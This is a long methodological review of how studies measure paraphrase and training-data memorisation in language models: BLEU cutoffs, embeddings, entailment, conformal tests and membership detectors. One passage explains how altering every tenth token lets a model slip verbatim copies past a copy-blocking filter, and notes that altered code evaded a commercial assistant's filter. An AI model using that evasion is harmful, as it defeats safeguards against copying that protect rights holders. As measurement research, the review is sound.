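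Lemesle and colleagues also measured how closely each score followed character edit distance. They did this separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, because within either group a measure of meaning should depend little on how many characters changed. Both BLEU and BERTScore largely reflected changes in wording. BLEU's correlations with edit distance ran from −0.57 to −0.84. Those for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words rather than the words themselves, ran from −0.55 to −0.86.

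ParaPLUIE prompts a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Probabilities of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" give a score of ln 8, or about 2.1. Equal probabilities give zero, so zero can serve as the cutoff without fitting it to data. With worked examples in the prompt, the score's correlations with edit distance lay between 0 and −0.25. On balanced samples from all five sets, it was right 77% of the time with a cutoff of zero, while BLEU was right 61% of the time with its best cutoff.

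ParaPLUIE's cutoff of zero is less reliable than it looks. With a plainer prompt, the model answered "yes" so readily that a cutoff of zero gave only 56% accuracy on PAWS, and the best cutoff on the mixed samples was about 18. The worked examples also came from MRPC and PAWS, and Mistral, the model behind the score, may have trained on both sets. The three new sets guard against this overlap, but one has only 146 pairs, and on the LLM set ParaPLUIE did no better than accepting every pair. Lemesle and colleagues suspect that models that write paraphrases and models that judge them have the same flaws.

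### One test set is not enough

A classifier can also learn the peculiarities of its test set. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, assembled ten test sets: three with both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, five with only non-paraphrases, and two with only paraphrases. They trained the network XLM-R on PAWS and compared it with Llama 3 8B, a small general language model.

On a multilingual version of PAWS, XLM-R was wrong 15.2% of the time and Llama 3 44.7%. But in a set where people had rated every pair as clearly different in meaning, XLM-R accepted 46.6% of the pairs as paraphrases and Llama 3 accepted 12.9%. Averaged over all the objectives, XLM-R's error was 27.5% and Llama 3's was 21.1%. Training on difficult pairs had taught XLM-R to handle swapped words, but it remained unreliable on ordinary pairs. Replacing a quarter of the difficult non-paraphrases in training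 with random pairs helped slightly, but replacing three quarters made the overall error much worse.

Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, also found that models that did well on standard yes-or-no tests had trouble judging how much meaning two sentences shared. Using a similarity cutoff assumes that ability, since it means treating the score as a measure of how much meaning the sentences share.

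### Embedding similarity

The most common replacement for BLEU turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers from a neural network trained to give related texts similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is usually the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This score can be high for paraphrases that share no words, but also for texts on the same topic that contradict each other.

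A high cosine similarity means little without a baseline. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 99% for language models' answers, but single-word BLEU below 8%. The paper interprets this as comparable understanding in different words. But two of the models that differed widely in word overlap were only 0.31 percentage points apart on cosine similarity. The same pattern would also appear if nearly everything scored 99% on this measure. Scores for answers known to be wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

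Embedding cutoffs are often better founded than BLEU cutoffs because researchers fit them to human labels, but the fit can be poor. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.89 for one of Google's Gemini embedding models. That cutoff gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the cutoff accepts, but the score was only 0.72. A hypothesis about the effect of offering people an alternative option and one about political conspiracy statements had a cosine similarity of 0.875, so the cutoff rejects the pair by 0.015.

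*SPARTA* (2025), which rewords instructions for image-analysis models, uses a cutoff of 0.825 with a different embedding model. At that cutoff, 67.1% of accepted pairs were paraphrases. Neither number transfers to another model or another kind of text. In Lemesle and colleagues' comparison, BERTScore's best cutoff was 0.61 on one dataset and 0.96 on another.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. An entailment classifier takes two texts in order and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neither. If each text entails the other, they have the same content. "The council closed the lighthouse in March" follows from the original lighthouse sentence but does not entail it, because it leaves out the storm. Running the classifier in both directions detects this omission, while testing only whether the original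 entails the shorter sentence would miss it.

Checking entailment in both directions is the closest of the automatic methods to a definition of paraphrase, and its cutoff follows from that definition, since each passage must entail the other. The classifier's errors accumulate across the two checks. If it recognises a true entailment 90% of the time and its errors in the two directions are independent, it accepts only 81% of true paraphrases. The rule is also strict for long passages, where one dropped detail breaks the equivalence. It therefore suits a test of whether a rewrite preserved everything, but not a search for passages that repeat most of a document's content.

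### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge directly whether two sentences mean the same thing, with or without ParaPLUIE's use of probabilities. The wording of the question then partly sets the cutoff. When Michail and colleagues asked Llama 3 whether two sentences were "paraphrases", it wrongly accepted 10.1% of non-paraphrases and wrongly rejected 11.8% of paraphrases. When they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent", it wrongly accepted 1.2% and wrongly rejected 41.0%. Without worked examples, the model rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster" under every wording they tried.

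That was a small model from 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. Its sensitivity to wording is a reason to test any judge with the study's exact prompt, on labelled pairs like those it will judge. SPARTA checked its judge, found that it accepted too many false paraphrases, and added the embedding filter to compensate.

### Human audit

All of these methods rely on human labels, so the most direct option is to have people read a sample of the pairs, though their judgements are not perfectly consistent either. For PAWS, individual raters agreed with the majority on 92.0% of the Quora pairs and 94.7% of the Wikipedia pairs built by swapping. On 338 very similar sentence pairs in PARAPHRASUS, a semantics expert and a student disagreed about 56, or one in six, and still disagreed about 13 of those after discussion. Some pairs have no clear answer, and readers can't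 see this when a study reports only a final label.

An audit does not need to be large. PAWS raters took about 24 seconds per judgement, so five raters could each label the same 500 short pairs in under 17 hours of combined work, though 50-token passages would take longer. Even 200 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to estimate an error rate of 20% to within about 5.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Labelling pairs on both sides of a cutoff would also provide estimates that the cutoff alone does not, namely the share of accepted pairs and the share of rejected pairs that have the same content.

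### BLEU as a measure of wording alone

Despite these limits, BLEU is suitable for testing claims of near-verbatim copying, which need only a measure of wording. A high score is good evidence of such copying whatever the passage means. BLEU can also show which of two rewriting methods changes wording more, if the comparison covers many passages with the same settings. *SMCLM* (2025), a study of paraphrase generation, reports BLEU as a measure of lexical similarity alongside separate measures of meaning.

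In that study's Quora and image-caption data, the reference paraphrases were so close to the source sentences that copying the input unchanged earned high overlap scores. BLEU against those references is therefore a poor measure of paraphrase quality, because it would reward a program that only copied its input.

The reply fails when a study draws a conclusion from a low score. Without smoothing, the lighthouse paraphrase scores zero, and so does the sentence about storms and coastal towns that only shares its topic. A score below the cutoff therefore cannot show that a model produced new content or that it retained nothing of the original. In a paraphrase test, a low score confirms that the rewrites changed the wording, but a tester still needs a check on meaning, based on readers' judgements, to know whether they are paraphrases.

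## How memorisation studies set their cutoffs

Most memorisation studies measure copied wording, so a score such as BLEU suits them. Researchers still need to decide how high the score must be before an output counts as memorised. Some choose the cutoff by reading examples or borrow it from another field. Others calculate it from the model's behaviour on text outside its training data, so the cutoff has a known error rate.

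### Where 0.75 comes from

The cutoff of 0.75 comes from *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022), in which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether a model still leaks its training text when a filter stops it from copying that text word for word.

One memorisation study used a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens that also occurs in the training data, the filter blocks it and the model chooses another. To save space, the researchers stored only runs that occur at least ten times. They used a Bloom filter, a compact record that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. For the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes, the record took up 1.6 gigabytes.

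The tests used GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Each model received 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and generated the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data for the filter to have stored them.

The filtered models still copied, and their outputs had an average BLEU score of about 0.6 against the true continuations. They would misspell a word, adjust the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then return to the original text. If a filter stores every ten-token run in a passage, a model can get past it by changing tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 of a 50-token continuation and copying the other 45. That output has a BLEU score of 0.765. Lightly altered copies of public code also got past the filter of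 a code assistant already on the market.

Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score was above 0.75. With this cutoff, they found up to twice as many memorised continuations in the unfiltered models as they had with exact matching. We can't infer from this what share of the Pile the models memorised, because the researchers deliberately sampled as many heavily repeated passages as rare ones.

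They also applied the rule to GPT-3 and PaLM, whose training data is unpublished, using texts the models had very probably seen. Given the first 100 words of each of 100 famous speeches, one version of GPT-3 continued 20 of them closely enough to pass. When the prompts were all in lower case, it still continued 14.

### A number chosen by eye

Ippolito and colleagues chose a BLEU cutoff of 0.75 by reading examples. They preferred BLEU to edit distance because language researchers find it easier to interpret. In an appendix, they write that they set the cutoff high "so as to avoid false-negatives" and to get a reliable lower bound on memorisation.

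These two aims conflict, because a higher cutoff produces more false negatives (memorised outputs that the rule misses). A high cutoff avoids false positives, as a lower bound requires, so "false negatives" is probably a slip for "false positives". The rest of the appendix fits this reading, since every output they examined above 0.75 was clearly memorised, and so were some below it.

The main text is more cautious. It warns that the rule may wrongly count some cases as memorisation and miss others, and that a human judge might not recognise every case above the cutoff as memorisation. It therefore advises against simply building the rule into a filter, which could block a lot of text that isn't memorised.

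Their published examples near the cutoff, with scores from 0.76 to 0.79, are easy to recognise as copies. One is a speech about nostalgia with a word and some quotation marks missing, another is a pop lyric with a few altered lines, and the third is a copyright notice that closely matches the original before switching to a different clause. But all the texts in these experiments were in the models' training data, or very likely to be, so reading the outputs could not show how often a model would score above 0.75 on a passage it was not trained on. With legal boilerplate, that might happen fairly often.

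### The same cutoff in a study of removal

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) use 0.75 for a different purpose. They edit a model's weights to stop it from reproducing particular passages, so they first need a list of passages that it reproduces.

One study starts with a quick screen of ten million sentences from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. At each position in a sentence, the model sees the real text up to that point and predicts the next token. The study compares these predictions with the real tokens in every 20-token window, and keeps the best window if its BLEU score is above 0.5. Giving the model the correct text after every mistake inflates its scores, so in a second test it writes all 20 tokens by itself. The study keeps only passages that score at least 0.75 on this test. Of 6,831 candidates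 from the screen, 634 pass.

A loose cutoff works well for the screen because the second test removes its false positives. Hakimi and colleagues also compute BLEU on token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model, so the text is split into the model's own tokens. However, a cutoff of 0.75 is stricter for 20 tokens than for the 50 that Ippolito and colleagues used, as the earlier BLEU calculations showed.

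After editing the weights, the researchers test whether the model can still produce each passage by collecting 21 outputs, using several ways of choosing tokens. They count the passage as recoverable if any output has a BLEU score of at least 0.75. A strict cutoff makes claims of memorisation more cautious, but here it makes successful removal easier to claim, because an edit can pass the test by changing only two separate tokens out of 20.

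Exact matching would make the edits look even more effective. With one version of the method, 50.00% of the passages remained recoverable at the 0.75 cutoff, but only 5.21%, about a tenth as many, were recoverable word for word. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that their test would also miss a paraphrase of the passage, and claim only to have reduced reproduction, not to have removed the information.

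### A cutoff borrowed from translation

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) tested whether their own model, which covers 34 European languages, had memorised its training data. They gave it the first half of each of 965 documents from the final part of that data and compared its continuation with the second half. Their metric was chrF++ rather than BLEU. It counts shared runs of characters as well as words, and its maximum is 100. They examined every document that scored above 45, which in translation research roughly corresponds to poor but intelligible output.

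There were 51 such documents, of which 36 were computer code or parallel translations. Bergmanis and colleagues had arranged the translation documents with all the source sentences in the first half and their translations in the second, so a model that translates competently could score well on them without having memorised any of the text.

When they read the flagged documents in ordinary prose, they found several explanations for the high scores:

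- An Estonian medical text had occurred at least five times in the training data, so memorisation is plausible.
- In English and French documents, the model had copied boilerplate from a web page and then written about a different topic.
- The Bosnian, Slovak, German and Romanian documents were only about 75 words long. Their scores were high because the continuation and the original shared a topic, with no verbatim copying.

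This mixture is not surprising, because a chrF++ score that indicates an intelligible translation has no particular connection to memorisation. The count of 51 would have been of little use without reading the documents, and even reading them could not reveal memorised text that scored below 45.

### Trying every cutoff

A study can also show how its result changes as the cutoff moves. The team behind Minerva, a mathematical language model from 2022, did this to check whether the model was solving test problems by reciting published solutions. They generated 256 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Then they discarded every solution whose BLEU score against the official one exceeded a cutoff, took the most common answer among the rest, and plotted accuracy as they lowered the cutoff.

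Accuracy held up even at fairly low cutoffs, so the model did not depend on near-copies of the official solutions. Such copies were also uncommon. Only 160 of the 5,000 problems had a correct solution with a BLEU score of 80 or more out of 100, and those solutions tended to be short.

Because the plot covers a range of cutoffs, the researchers don't have to defend one number, but BLEU still doesn't measure meaning. If the model had memorised a solution and reworded it, the reworded version would have a low score and stay in the vote at every cutoff. So would a solution that reached a memorised final answer by different steps.

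### Why a cutoff needs unseen text

None of these cutoffs comes with an error rate. To find one, researchers have to run the same test on text the model did not train on and see how much of it meets the cutoff.

In a deliberately extreme example, Cooper and colleagues put 50 tokens of text in the prompt and asked a version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from newer Wikipedia articles, because it only had to copy the text. Without the second figure, the first might look like extensive memorisation.

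One earlier test can have the same problem. It counts a quotation as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a well-known 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which the model could not have memorised because he made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after training ended.

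### The conformal test

To turn this kind of comparison into a rule, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates.
2. Collect N controls, which are passages that the model did not train on but that match the candidates in source, format and length.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, written α, before looking at any scores.
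4. Score every candidate and control in exactly the same way. Cooper and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to the true continuation of the passage.
5. For each candidate, calculate a p-value from its rank among the controls, and claim memorisation if the p-value is no greater than α.

The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

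The added ones count the candidate itself, so p is the share of all N + 1 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's. A small p means that almost no unseen passage scores as high.

With 999 controls and an α of 1%, the denominator is 1,000, so a candidate passes if the numerator is 10 or less.

| Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Memorisation claim at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | Yes |
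| 9 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.011 | No |
| 200 | 0.201 | No |

At most nine controls can score as high as the candidate or higher, so the candidate must score strictly above the tenth-highest control score, which is the cutoff. In general, the cutoff is the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number.

If a candidate was not in the training data and the matching is good, nothing distinguishes it from the controls, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. This calculation doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

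A study can also set a cutoff this way for a score that isn't a probability, such as BLEU. It could have the model continue 999 unseen passages, compute the BLEU score of each output against the true continuation, and use the tenth-highest score as the cutoff. That cutoff might be well below 0.75 for literary prose and above it for legal boilerplate, but in both cases it would have a stated false-positive rate.

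### What the guarantee leaves out

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 50 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no result could be significant at the 1% level. A significant result at that level requires at least 99 controls, and with exactly 99, the candidate has to beat all of them.

The 1% is also an average over the sets of controls a researcher might draw. The cutoff varies between sets and tends to be higher when a set contains unusually predictable passages. If the 999 controls are independent random draws, the cutoff's true false-positive rate will lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets. Using more controls narrows this range.

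The rate applies to each candidate separately, so even a low rate produces many false claims in a large search, as in the earlier example of an archive of a million articles. A large search therefore needs a stricter α or a further correction.

The test limits false positives but not false negatives. A candidate that fails may still be memorised, because a different prompt might have led the model to produce it.

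The argument depends on how well the controls match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict for some reason other than training, the cutoff will be too low and the test will count text as memorised when it isn't. Such a difference can easily arise, as it did in the WikiMIA benchmark, where a plain classifier could tell old Wikipedia articles from new ones. Cooper and colleagues also use article dates to separate training text from controls. They reduce the gap by taking candidates from 2021 to 2023 and controls from 2024, but they accept that researchers can only do their best to match the two.

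### Calibrated cutoffs for Wikipedia

Calibrated cutoffs vary widely between kinds of test. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B 5,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 controls. When they counted exact 10-token matches as memorisation, the false-positive rate was 24% of the apparent memorisation rate.

The probability a model assigns to the true continuation allows an adjustable cutoff, unlike exact match, which is a yes-or-no score. For a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the cutoff was 0.95 for 10-token continuations and 0.0000089 for 50-token continuations. The cutoff is high for short continuations because they are often so predictable that only near-certainty counts as evidence of memorisation.

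Cooper and colleagues estimated how much the model had memorised by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the cutoff. The estimate was 1.06% with 10-token continuations and 2.64% with 50-token ones. Comparing the two lengths by raw counts of exact matches would give the wrong order, because there were about ten times as many matches at 10 tokens as at 50.

### Calibrated cutoffs for books

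A single book provides no population to sample from, so the conformal guarantee does not apply. Cooper and colleagues instead compared each book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. They split both books into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, and used the highest window score from the newer book as the cutoff for the older one.

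The cutoffs ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. They are this small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A continuation with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> has a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token. Prose that the model had never seen did not reach that probability.

By this standard, the model had memorised about two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (the 68.5% mentioned earlier), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. A study that scores outputs with BLEU would miss most of this memorisation because, at 1,000 attempts per second, a continuation with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of appearing.

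The cutoffs depend on a judgement about which quotations to remove from the controls, because new books quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen. Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations when a web search confirmed an older source. This is reasonable, but removing high-scoring windows from the control can only lower the cutoff and increase the amount of memorisation found. To check how much of the result rested on weak evidence, they multiplied each cutoff by 100,000. The figure for *The Hunger Games* fell from 53.3% to 46.4%, and that for *The Da Vinci Code* from 68.5% to 55.6%, so most of the result does not depend on the exact cutoff.

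### A cheaper baseline

Unseen text of the right kind can be hard to find. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid the need for it by comparing a continuation's probability after its own prompt with a baseline, its average probability after thousands of random prompts from the training data. "The United States of America" is fairly likely after many prompts, so a model that produces it need not have memorised any particular sentence.

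One test counts a continuation as memorised if it is likely enough after its own prompt (the words that precede it in the training data) and if the ratio of that probability to its probability after random prompts is above a cutoff. In the Llama and OPT model families, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, was only 3 times as likely after its own prompt, "special prosecutor", as after random ones, while "Autonomie Club" was 3,358 times as likely after its own prompt.

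The ratio identifies phrases that are common everywhere, but it works less well for phrases that are predictable from their context. Almost any sensible continuation is more likely after its own prompt than after a random one, because its own prompt introduces the topic. To allow for this, Tiwari and colleagues set the cutoff at the average ratio for a group of continuations known to be easy to predict. But unless all the ratios in that group are equal, some are above the average, and those continuations would pass this part of the test despite being easy to predict. Tiwari and colleagues state that their cutoff does not guarantee a fixed false-positive rate. Matched controls account for both kinds of predictability, so the conformal test is preferable when suitable controls exist.

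### Adding up the near-copies

The probability of one exact continuation excludes copies with small variations, which are the reason Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU. A model may be very likely to reproduce a passage with a different dash or a missing comma, but unlikely to reproduce it perfectly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a few months before the conformal test, accounts for these variations by adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies.

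Memorisation studies define a near-copy by the number of token edits that separate it from the original, usually allowing up to five in 50 tokens. One version of the rule compares the texts position by position and counts only replacements, while another also counts insertions and deletions.

Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.1431 of producing the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Two near-copies had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of producing one of the three was 0.3579. The chance of producing either the exact continuation or any near-copy that the method could find was 0.716, about five times the chance of producing the exact continuation alone.

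Checking every possible near-copy of a passage is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two tokens replaced. Sampling outputs and counting the near-copies also takes a lot of compute, since a reliable estimate for a rare passage can require about 100,000 samples.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search instead. At each step, the program extends 20 partial continuations with each of the model's 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most likely results. At the last step it keeps all of them, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound on the model's probability of producing a near-copy, because the search calculates the exact probability of each near-copy it finds but may miss some. It takes about as much computation as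 generating 20 samples.

The search misses little of importance because a likely continuation consists mostly of the model's most probable token at each step. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the total probability is at least 0.001. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most 1/1,024, which is below the cutoff. A single continuation that meets the cutoff can therefore contain at most nine such tokens out of 50.

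The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce under different rules.

| What counts | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step favourite continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Any continuation, with a total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive rule finds about four times as many passages as the strictest. All the rates stayed close to zero for 5,000 passages written after the model's training data, which is evidence that the increase reflects memorisation and not just a looser rule.

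Many of the additional cases involve tiny differences. For Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met the cutoff only when near-copies counted, and the exact text of 1,289 of these had zero probability under the sampling method. In one case, with a total probability of 0.777, the typical change was a space after a dash. Other edits involved spelling, punctuation and minor grammar. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on several editions of the book.

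A limit of five edits is easier to interpret than a BLEU cutoff of 0.75 because it allows the same number of changes wherever they fall. But a copy with a "not" added passes both tests.

### Why paraphrases remain out of reach

With well-matched controls, calibration gives a claim of memorisation a known false-positive rate, but the range of outputs the claim covers still depends on the score. All the calibrated scores above measure the probability of particular strings of tokens, or of strings within a few edits of them. The lighthouse paraphrase is sixteen word edits from its sixteen-word original, far outside any such limit, and a limit loose enough to include it would also admit sentences on unrelated subjects.

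A researcher could replace the edit limit with a measure of meaning and calibrate it in the same way. Cooper and colleagues explain that memorisation studies tend to avoid this because it is hard to design a measure of meaning that detects memorised text without also detecting generalisation. A model that writes an accurate paragraph about the French Revolution may have memorised a particular account or learned the facts from thousands.

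A tolerance that covers paraphrases would also make controls harder to find. Under the conformal test, a control must have no counterpart in the training data within the study's tolerance. If the tolerance covers only small edits, a Wikipedia article from 2024 usually qualifies. If it covers paraphrases, a 2024 article about the French Revolution does not, because the training data contains the same content in other words. The controls would need both new content and new wording, as in accounts of very recent or invented events, and the candidates would have to match them in every other respect.

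## The reasoning behind a paraphrase test and the controls it needs

Paraphrases are hard to count as memorised output, but they help show what a detector responds to. If rewording alone changes a detector's score, the detector responds to wording. Showing that it responds to *memorised* wording is harder, because rewording also changes a text's style, length and predictability, which can affect the score even if no model has memorised anything.

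### Two kinds of detector

A membership detector infers what another model trained on, usually from that model's loss. Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, explain that paraphrasing a member, meaning a text the model trained on, should raise the loss because the model trained only on the original wording. The loss should change less for a non-member, since the model trained on neither version.

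The effect of rewording on loss depends on how much of the text changes. When Ren and colleagues reworded whole training passages, the average loss rose only slightly. When they kept the first half and reworded the second, the loss on the second half rose much more. They suggest that the original opening makes the memorised continuation more likely and so any other continuation less likely. Rewording half a passage is a sensitive test for memorised wording, but it can't show how a detector handles a text with none of its original wording.

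A classifier may have memorised its training examples, or it may have learned a surface cue that a whole class shares. To tell which, a tester needs reworded versions of both the training examples and fresh examples. If rewording lowers accuracy from 99% to 89% on the training examples but only from 90% to 88% on fresh ones, the classifier probably memorised some of its training examples. If accuracy falls by about 30 points on both, a shared cue is the better explanation.

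The fresh examples must not repeat training examples, even in slightly altered form. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains classifiers to detect a language model's errors, puts all versions of a problem in the same split, so no template or near-duplicate appears in both training and testing.

### Rewording the query or the training text

Most paraphrase tests reword a text before giving it to a membership detector. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had GPT-4 reword passages from the training data of Pythia models, then checked whether detectors still flagged them. This tests whether a detector can recognise training text in different words.

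Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, reworded the training text, fine-tuned models on the rewrites, and tested whether detectors would flag the original passages as training data. They had in mind a copyright dispute in which a developer disguises a work before training on it and the judge cannot see the training data. The fine-tuning data did not contain the original wording, so a detector that relies on exact wording should fail. But the base model may already have been trained on the originals, so they also tested it without fine-tuning.

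Rewording the training text means every query is an original passage, so the rewriter's style cannot make the members' queries look different from the non-members'. But each version of the data requires a new training run.

### Rewording the non-members too

In a test that rewords the queries, the essential control is to reword non-members in the same way as members. Here is an invented example, with average losses per token:

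| | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| Non-members | 2.6 | 3.0 | +0.4 |

The model never saw the non-members, so their increase of 0.4 reflects the general effect of rewording. Only the remaining 0.1 can be credited to the loss of memorised wording:

effect of memorised wording = (change for members) − (change for non-members) = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

Without the non-members, a tester would credit memorisation with the whole 0.5, five times too much.

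Duan and colleagues compared reworded members only with non-members in their original wording. In the example, this would mean comparing 2.9 with 2.6, which makes the reworded members look less like training text than passages outside the training data. Their results follow this pattern, as detectors flagged reworded members even less often than unaltered non-members. Losing the memorised wording could make a member score like a non-member, but it should not push the score past that point, so the rewriting itself probably caused part of the fall in detection.

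The subtraction assumes that rewording has the same general effect on both groups. The members and non-members should therefore match in source, date and length, and the same rewriter should process both with the same instructions. Ren and colleagues use an extra set of non-members that need not come from the same source as the texts under test. This makes the method easier to use, but a difference in genre could look like memorisation, for example if rewording affects news articles more than forum posts.

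Detecting small differences also requires many passages. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, an estimated difference of 0.1 between the groups has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.18 with 100 passages per group, and about 0.07 to 0.13 with 1,000. A large sample does not replace the control. Ren and colleagues show that when two groups differ at all in their average, the p-value shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. With enough passages, even non-members will show a statistically significant change after rewording, so the test must compare the two groups to see whether members changed more.

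A second model can also serve as the control. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures how a text's probability compares with that of its paraphrases on both the target model and a reference model, then takes the difference between the two results. Because both models receive the same paraphrases, the subtraction should cancel much of the effect of the paraphraser's style. Fu and colleagues train the reference model on text that the target model generates. If that text includes memorised passages, the reference model may learn them too, and the subtraction will remove some of the evidence of memorisation.

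### The same control for classifiers

If a tester rewords only one class of texts, a classifier can use the rewriter's style to tell the classes apart. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested a method that identifies AI-generated text from a model's internal activity. The method was less accurate when the researchers reworded both the human and the AI texts than when they reworded only the AI texts. Rewording by a model made the human texts look AI-generated, an effect the researchers could not have found by rewording only the AI texts.

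*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. It tested probes, small classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations. The probes wrongly flagged most harmless prompts that were worded like harmful ones, such as "How to make a bread", but did much better after GPT-4o reworded those prompts. The study did not reword the harmful prompts in the same way, so the probes may have been classifying GPT-4o's prose as harmless.

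Classifiers can also tell texts apart for reasons unrelated to the property under test. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to separate memorised passages from reworded versions and tested them on held-out passages. They then ran the same procedure on two sets of rewrites, neither of which the model had memorised. In the middle layers, the probes distinguished the two sets with an accuracy of roughly 0.7 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Rupa and Andy attribute only accuracy above this level to memorisation.

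Even after this subtraction, some of the remaining difference may not come from memorisation. The average difference was 0.323 for a small Pythia model and still 0.188 for a copy with random weights, which had memorised nothing because it was never trained. An untrained copy is therefore a useful further control when the tester has access to the network's design.

### Choosing a rewriting model

Replacing words is a weak way to reword a text. Duan and colleagues tried replacing random tokens with other random tokens, which makes a passage odd as well as different. They also tried replacing 5% of the tokens with similar ones, but this leaves the sentence structure almost intact. A capable language model can reorder clauses, merge sentences and choose new vocabulary while keeping the facts. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each passage five times, telling it to keep specific details and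 use a similar number of words.

These models have a recognisable style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, and chose longer words and a more varied vocabulary, even when told only to "rewrite". Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced these changes by about a third but did not reverse them.

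A rewriter can hide memorisation if its polished style is easier to predict than the original. Suppose losing the memorised wording raises a member's average loss by 0.30, while the smoother style lowers it by 0.25. The loss then rises by only 0.05. For non-members, rewording would change the loss by -0.25, because only the style effect applies. Subtracting that change from the member's 0.05 rise would recover the 0.30.

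Using several rewriters helps to rule out effects specific to one. Ertan and colleagues used three, trained a separate model on each one's rewrites, and averaged the results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, first used paraphrases from Claude, then found the same pattern with paraphrases from Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5. But van Nuenen's three models all changed the stories in the same direction, so agreement between rewriters does not rule out an effect of their shared style.

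A rewriter may also correct errors. If a passage gives the wrong year for a battle and the rewriter supplies the right one, the rewrite changes the meaning and loses a detail that could have been strong evidence of copying. If the rewriter was also trained on the source, it could restore phrases from the original or add facts that the passage does not contain.

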